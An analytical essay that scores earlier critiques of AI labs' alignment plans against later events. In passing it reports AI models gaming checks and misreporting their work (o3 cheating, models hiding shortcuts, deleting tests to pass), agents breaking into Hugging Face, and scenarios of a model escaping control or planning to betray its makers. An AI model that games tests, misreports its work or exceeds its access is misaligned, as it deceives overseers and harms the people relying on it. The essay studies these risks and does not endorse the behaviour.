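Anyone who audits a roadmap could turn out to be wrong, so it is worth knowing how earlier critics have done. People have published critiques of AI safety plans for years, and some are now old enough to check. Four measures help:

1. **Reply.** Did the plan's author answer the critic?
2. **Concession.** Did either side admit a technical mistake?
3. **Change.** Did the plan change afterwards?
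4. **Prediction.** Did events turn out as either side expected?

A developer's response to a critique doesn't show whether the critique was right. The developer might ignore a correct critique, or make the change it called for because of an unrelated problem. Some claims can be checked today, such as a claim that an existing safeguard doesn't work. Critics' most alarming predictions usually can't be checked yet, because they concern systems that nobody has built. Until those systems exist, the passage of time is not evidence for or against the predictions.

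### Byrnes and the researchers he criticised

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X by 25 April 2025, and Byrnes answered in a thread. Byrnes linked to both in his post, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, and kept his conclusion that the plan would fail. He mentions no reply from Silver in the post, although he gave his own email address and offered to talk.

Sutton's public position has not moved towards Byrnes's. Five months later he was still calling the fear of AI exaggerated, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. He has since cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. One reason may be that the two men want different things. Sutton argued at a 2023 conference that granting advanced AI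 agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* Byrnes argues that the proposed reward won't make agents do what people want, but somebody who doubts that they always should has less reason to be troubled by that.

In 2025 Silver's case for safety relied on a reward that users would correct, but by April 2026 he was suggesting that people could watch agents in simulation. Watching might catch some bad agents, but Byrnes's main complaint was that nobody knows which reward would produce good ones, and Silver still hasn't named one. LeCun has also shifted his emphasis from drives to guardrails, so Byrnes's point about the hunger drive no longer applies. Nothing shows that Byrnes caused either change. LeCun was already complaining in 2023 that nobody could directly constrain a chatbot's answers to satisfy objectives, which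 is the problem his guardrails are meant to solve.

Most of Byrnes's predictions are about agents that don't exist yet, but one was about a model already on sale. In April 2025 a commenter brought up the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3. Byrnes called it a minor problem in the training set-up, which the big companies would correct "in the very near future without any new ideas", if they hadn't already. He reasoned that if feedback can teach a model that right answers are good, it can also teach the model that flagrant lying and cheating are bad.

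Byrnes was too optimistic, but his prediction seems to deserve half a point because he did better on flagrant cheating. METR was still catching o3 cheating in June, and a year after his comment, Redwood Research described Anthropic models that oversold their work and hid their shortcuts. The most effective fix in Anthropic's own experiment was not an obvious one: telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. On flagrant cheating, a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observes that earlier models deleted all of a program's tests to get a passing result more often than current ones do. Much of the remaining cheating is in work that is hard to check, where the feedback Byrnes had in mind isn't readily available.

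Byrnes expected less trouble from current models than they have caused, so this mistake doesn't suggest that he exaggerates danger. But it is relevant to his larger argument that developers will train away the early signs of deception and then congratulate themselves. If those signs are harder to remove than he thought, people will have longer to learn from them.

### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk explained in 2023 how his new company, xAI, would make a superintelligence safe. He wanted a maximally curious and truth-seeking AI, which he thought would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

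Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's evil counterpart in the Super Mario games. The idea is that an AI trained to be good also learns what being bad involves, so a small push could flip it to the opposite character.

Musk gives a reason for his claim, but Alexander thought the reason was bad. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually suffer for it. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or study both and use half of humanity as a control group. It might also learn all it wanted to know about happy people and move on. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they found out.

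Alexander also doubted that anyone could train such an AI. Suppose xAI rewards every action that looks curious, and the AI goes looking for Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to want certainty about every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could get that certainty by destroying the solar system, which would leave nothing to be uncertain about. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and also tell it to stop.

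Two years later, xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried rewriting the instructions that Grok receives before each user's message, then complained that the problem lay in the underlying model. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", which is almost the opposite of truth-seeking, and he hoped to fix this by training new versions on cleaner data. This account comes from *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

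Yudkowsky and Soares count the episode as a success for their prediction that the plan would fail because nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they also argue that how a company trains a young AI to talk has little bearing on what it will pursue as a superintelligence. So if Grok had behaved perfectly, they would not have counted that against their prediction.

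To use invented numbers, suppose an embarrassing failure of this kind had an 80% chance of happening if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, and a 60% chance if they are wrong, since other companies' chatbots have also failed embarrassingly. A reader who thought they had a 50% chance of being right should then raise that to 57%. The episode is much better evidence for the modest claim that xAI couldn't reliably get the chatbot it wanted in 2025. Alexander's fruit-fly objection remains untested, because nobody has built a maximally curious superintelligence.

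Alexander's dismissal of the Waluigi effect has held up less well. He noted that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi and that he had never seen it start praising Hitler. MechaHitler looks like a counterexample, but an imperfect one, because xAI had told Grok to be less restrained, and the theory is about an AI trained to be good. Anthropic's experiment on cheating is more relevant. A model that learned to cheat at coding also began to cooperate with malicious users, so learning a narrow behavior can change a model's conduct quite broadly. Alexander was right that there was little evidence for the effect in 2023, but he would need to argue the point again today. His other reply to Musk still stands. If an AI can flip to its opposite, a curious AI could come to love boredom and replace cities with moon dust.

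### OpenAI's invited critics

OpenAI's 2022 plan drew several critiques because two of its opponents, Yudkowsky and Soares, asked for them. In a post written up by their colleague Rob Bensinger, they disagreed with the plan but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it, and they encouraged readers to write up their own thoughts. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* was one response and took about a week to write. Yudkowsky and Soares also challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans. Both companies eventually did roughly that, though perhaps for other reasons. Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, and Google DeepMind published a technical plan in 2025.

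Søren Elverlin responded to the same call with *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, written soon after ChatGPT launched. He tested the plan against a management checklist that requires goals to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound.

| Criterion | Elverlin's complaint | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Nobody has defined "value aligned" or "follow human intent" precisely enough to write as code | Still true |
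| Measurable | Nobody has a good way to quantify either | Companies now score models with automated audits, but people disagree about what the scores show |
| Achievable | An AI able to do alignment research is unlikely to be too narrow to be dangerous | AI does useful alignment research where there is a score to improve, and the models that do it are general-purpose |
| Relevant | Success would not end the danger from other developers' AI | Still true |
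| Time-bound | The plan has no dates, and no criteria for moving from one phase to the next | OpenAI set a four-year deadline in 2023 and disbanded the team in 2024 |

In the third row, each side got something right. OpenAI had hoped for a research assistant narrower than a general-purpose system, and Elverlin was right that research would require general ability. But he inferred that such an AI would be too dangerous to use, and Anthropic has used one for months without a catastrophe. He could reply that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that this should count as dangerous.

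He had also complained that the plan barely mentioned resources. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it set a deadline and promised a share of its computing power. On paper, this was the change he wanted, though nothing shows that OpenAI was responding to him. Some critics were also too generous about the new version. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* welcomed "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" while remaining deeply sceptical of the plan. The team reportedly never got the computing power, so the scepticism has proved more accurate than the praise.

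Elverlin conceded two points in the comments, neither of which affects the table. He had objected to OpenAI's broad use of the word "alignment", arguing that the goal is an AI that doesn't kill everyone. A researcher who had used the word for years replied that it had never meant only that, and Elverlin agreed. He also accepted that how easily people got around ChatGPT's rules was only weak evidence that the launch hadn't gone as OpenAI expected.

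He also made some guesses that he labelled speculative, including that OpenAI's chief executive would refuse if the alignment team found a fundamental problem and asked the company to stop capabilities work. That exact situation has not come up in public, but a team that couldn't get its promised computing power would probably not have persuaded the company to stop either. In another comment he offered to bet that there would be no period of more than three months in which AI could contribute as much to alignment research as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did but couldn't drive from New York to San Francisco without human help. It would be easy to judge whether an AI could make the drive, but the two sides could argue for years about whether its research contribution matched the book's.

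Alexander also discussed another of OpenAI's statements in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an early 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while continuing to pump oil. He guessed that one of OpenAI's reasons for carrying on was that careful companies should race ahead now and use their lead to work on safety just before AI becomes dangerous, when an extra year of research would be more useful. Alexander was sceptical because this works only if the company can keep its lead and then actually slows down.

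The second doubt looks justified in Anthropic's case. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that others would carry on. Alexander did worse on timing. The predicted date for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had just moved from 2043 to 2031, and he thought this was a bit of an overreaction. Nobody knows the date yet, but 2031 no longer looked especially early by late 2026.

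Alexander also picked out a promise that people could check later. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. He asked who would decide that a rival had met this condition, and set a reminder to check by March 2024 whether OpenAI had made the clause firmer. As of December 2026, OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell whether that breaks the promise, because the clause doesn't specify who judges the odds.

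A company's plans can also move further from its critics' views over time. MIRI complained that OpenAI's 2025 account of its approach overlooked important considerations about alignment that the company had explicitly acknowledged.

### Forty-three reasons for pessimism

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons to expect that building AGI will kill everyone. Christiano replied a week later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepting about half of the reasons. In April 2026 a writer who goes by lc and isn't an alignment researcher published *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which compares both pieces with what had happened since.

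lc still agrees with most of the list but thinks the past four years have been kinder to Christiano. He had expected AI to learn from large numbers of short tasks and to speed up research by working alongside people, well before any system could invent a technology like nanotechnology by itself. That is a good description of 2026. Yudkowsky made fewer predictions about the years in between, and lc complains that phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution" do most of the work in his arguments. If a model behaves well, he can always say that it wasn't powerful enough to count.

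Some items on the list do apply to present systems. Yudkowsky argued that skills can't be kept apart, since nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. lc says this is wrong in the way that matters, because companies spend billions of dollars training AI in particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than the rest. Developers could therefore, in principle, train an AI to help with safety before it becomes dangerous in other ways. One commenter objected that models trained as programmers also become better lawyers, and that programming is exactly the skill a worried person would not want AI to be good at. Another sided with lc but said it was hard to judge without numbers. The AI companies probably know how much of the gain from training on one skill carries over to others, so Yudkowsky's prediction is testable, but not by the public.

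lc also points out that there has been no sudden jump in ability so far. A developer doesn't need the methods that aligned GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4. It needs methods that cover the smaller step from the model just before. A commenter replied that danger can jump even when ability doesn't. Suppose a model starts 50 points below the level at which it could escape its developers' control, and gains one point a month. For 50 months the danger is zero and every safety method appears to work. In the following months it climbs steadily, although nothing about the rate of progress has changed. Four smooth years are what we would expect to see whether or not such a threshold lies ahead, so they tell us little about it.

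In the discussion, lc also agreed to remove a section mocking Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows how to make a model care about things in the world instead of its own inputs. A commenter had explained that Yudkowsky meant there was no reliable way to do this on purpose, and lc accepted that the section argued against a straw man. Others thought lc was too kind to Christiano. One recalled that Christiano had lost a bet about how AI would do at the mathematical olympiad, and said he now gives only a 40% chance to the slow take-off he used to expect, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

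Parts of the re-evaluation are already dated after eight months. lc wrote that models accept new instructions without resistance, and that the only published counter-evidence was a contrived experiment from 2024. Apollo Research has since reported that GLM-5.3 reasoned about its own training without being prompted or set up to do so, though this is far from resisting its developers.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) makes a prediction that is easier to check: AI will be able to help with capabilities research long before it can help with alignment. In April, one of lc's commenters argued the opposite, saying that the published results on automated safety research were stronger because safety experiments tend to need less computing power, so AI agents can make more attempts for the same money. However, companies have good reasons not to publish their capabilities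 results, and Anthropic removed evidence of that kind from METR's report. Another commenter objected that these experiments aren't central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence, though the first commenter disagreed. So "long before" looks wrong for alignment work that can be scored, but may still be right for the harder kind.

Even if Christiano clearly proved the better forecaster, the danger would remain. His reply to Yudkowsky begins with their agreements, the first of which is that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control away from humanity.

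### The 2025 book on developers' plans

Chapter 11 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book criticises three plans: Musk's, LeCun's idea of making AI submissive, and OpenAI's plan to have AI solve alignment. The book offers few predictions to score. Lawfare's review noted that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time forecasting how quickly AGI will arrive or develop, but are confident that it will end in disaster.

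Yudkowsky and Soares's case against LeCun only partly applies to his design. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they argue that companies can't make an AI care about guardrails any more than they can make it care about a wonderful future. That would be a strong objection to a chatbot trained to respect limits, but LeCun's guardrails constrain the planner directly, so the system doesn't have to care about them. Yudkowsky and Soares also call LeCun's presentation too short on specifics to criticise in detail. That is fair for guardrails on a superintelligence, but the idea has since proved specific enough for other researchers to build and test on model vehicles and robot arms.

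Yudkowsky and Soares do identify a failed prediction by LeCun. In 2023 he said that language models were so hard to control that they were "not the type of system that we are going to give agency to", and that companies would never connect them to the internet and let them do whatever they want. Their counterexample is Truth Terminal, a language model that ran in an automatic loop and could post anything on Twitter. They could now also cite the agents that broke into Hugging Face. LeCun misjudged companies rather than the technology, but his general reassurance also depends on companies behaving sensibly.

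On automated alignment research, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. They use password rules as a non-AI example of how experts can fail to correct a known mistake. The man who wrote the American guidelines calling for passwords full of symbols and capitals apologised in 2017, when the guidelines were withdrawn because long, memorable passwords are more secure. Banks were still demanding the old kind in 2025. The example supports their claim that a company can employ experts and still ignore what they know, but it doesn't show that the experts can't recognise a good answer, since security specialists had recognised this one years earlier.

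They also describe a scenario they find all too plausible, in which a young AI openly says that it will one day betray its makers, and the company trains it to stop saying so. OpenAI has done better in one respect, because it tries not to penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

### A small sample from a small circle

Of these six critiques of particular plans, Byrnes wrote two, Alexander two, Elverlin one, and Yudkowsky and Soares one. If none of them changed the plan it criticised, and they were a random sample, critiques could still change plans up to 39% of the time at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that rate all six would have no effect about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Counting published changes could also miss some influence, because an author may show a critic a draft and quietly remove the weakest sentence.

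These critiques are far from a random sample. Most of the critics know one another's work and share many assumptions, and several wrote because Yudkowsky and Soares asked people to. They could critique only published plans, so a company that kept its plan secret escaped criticism. People are also more likely to remember a critique after something goes wrong. Alexander's essay on xAI would attract less interest today if Grok had not misbehaved.

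If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the record can only ever contain predictions that failed or are still unresolved. Critics can, however, make other predictions that follow from the same views and would come true or fail much sooner.

Yudkowsky has done this at least once. In September 2022 he set up a question on Manifold, a prediction market, about whether, by the end of 2026, people would understand any useful pattern inside a large language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. According to one of lc's commenters, his bets lowered the probability to 25%. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The penalty for a 25% forecast would be 0.56 if the answer is yes and 0.06 if it is no, compared with 0.25 either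 way for a 50% forecast.

One question isn't enough to tell skill from luck, and this one is ambiguous. As the commenter noted, the answer could be no because researchers failed to understand the models, or because the patterns they found were simple and already familiar. But the question has a date and a number, and it closes in less than four weeks.
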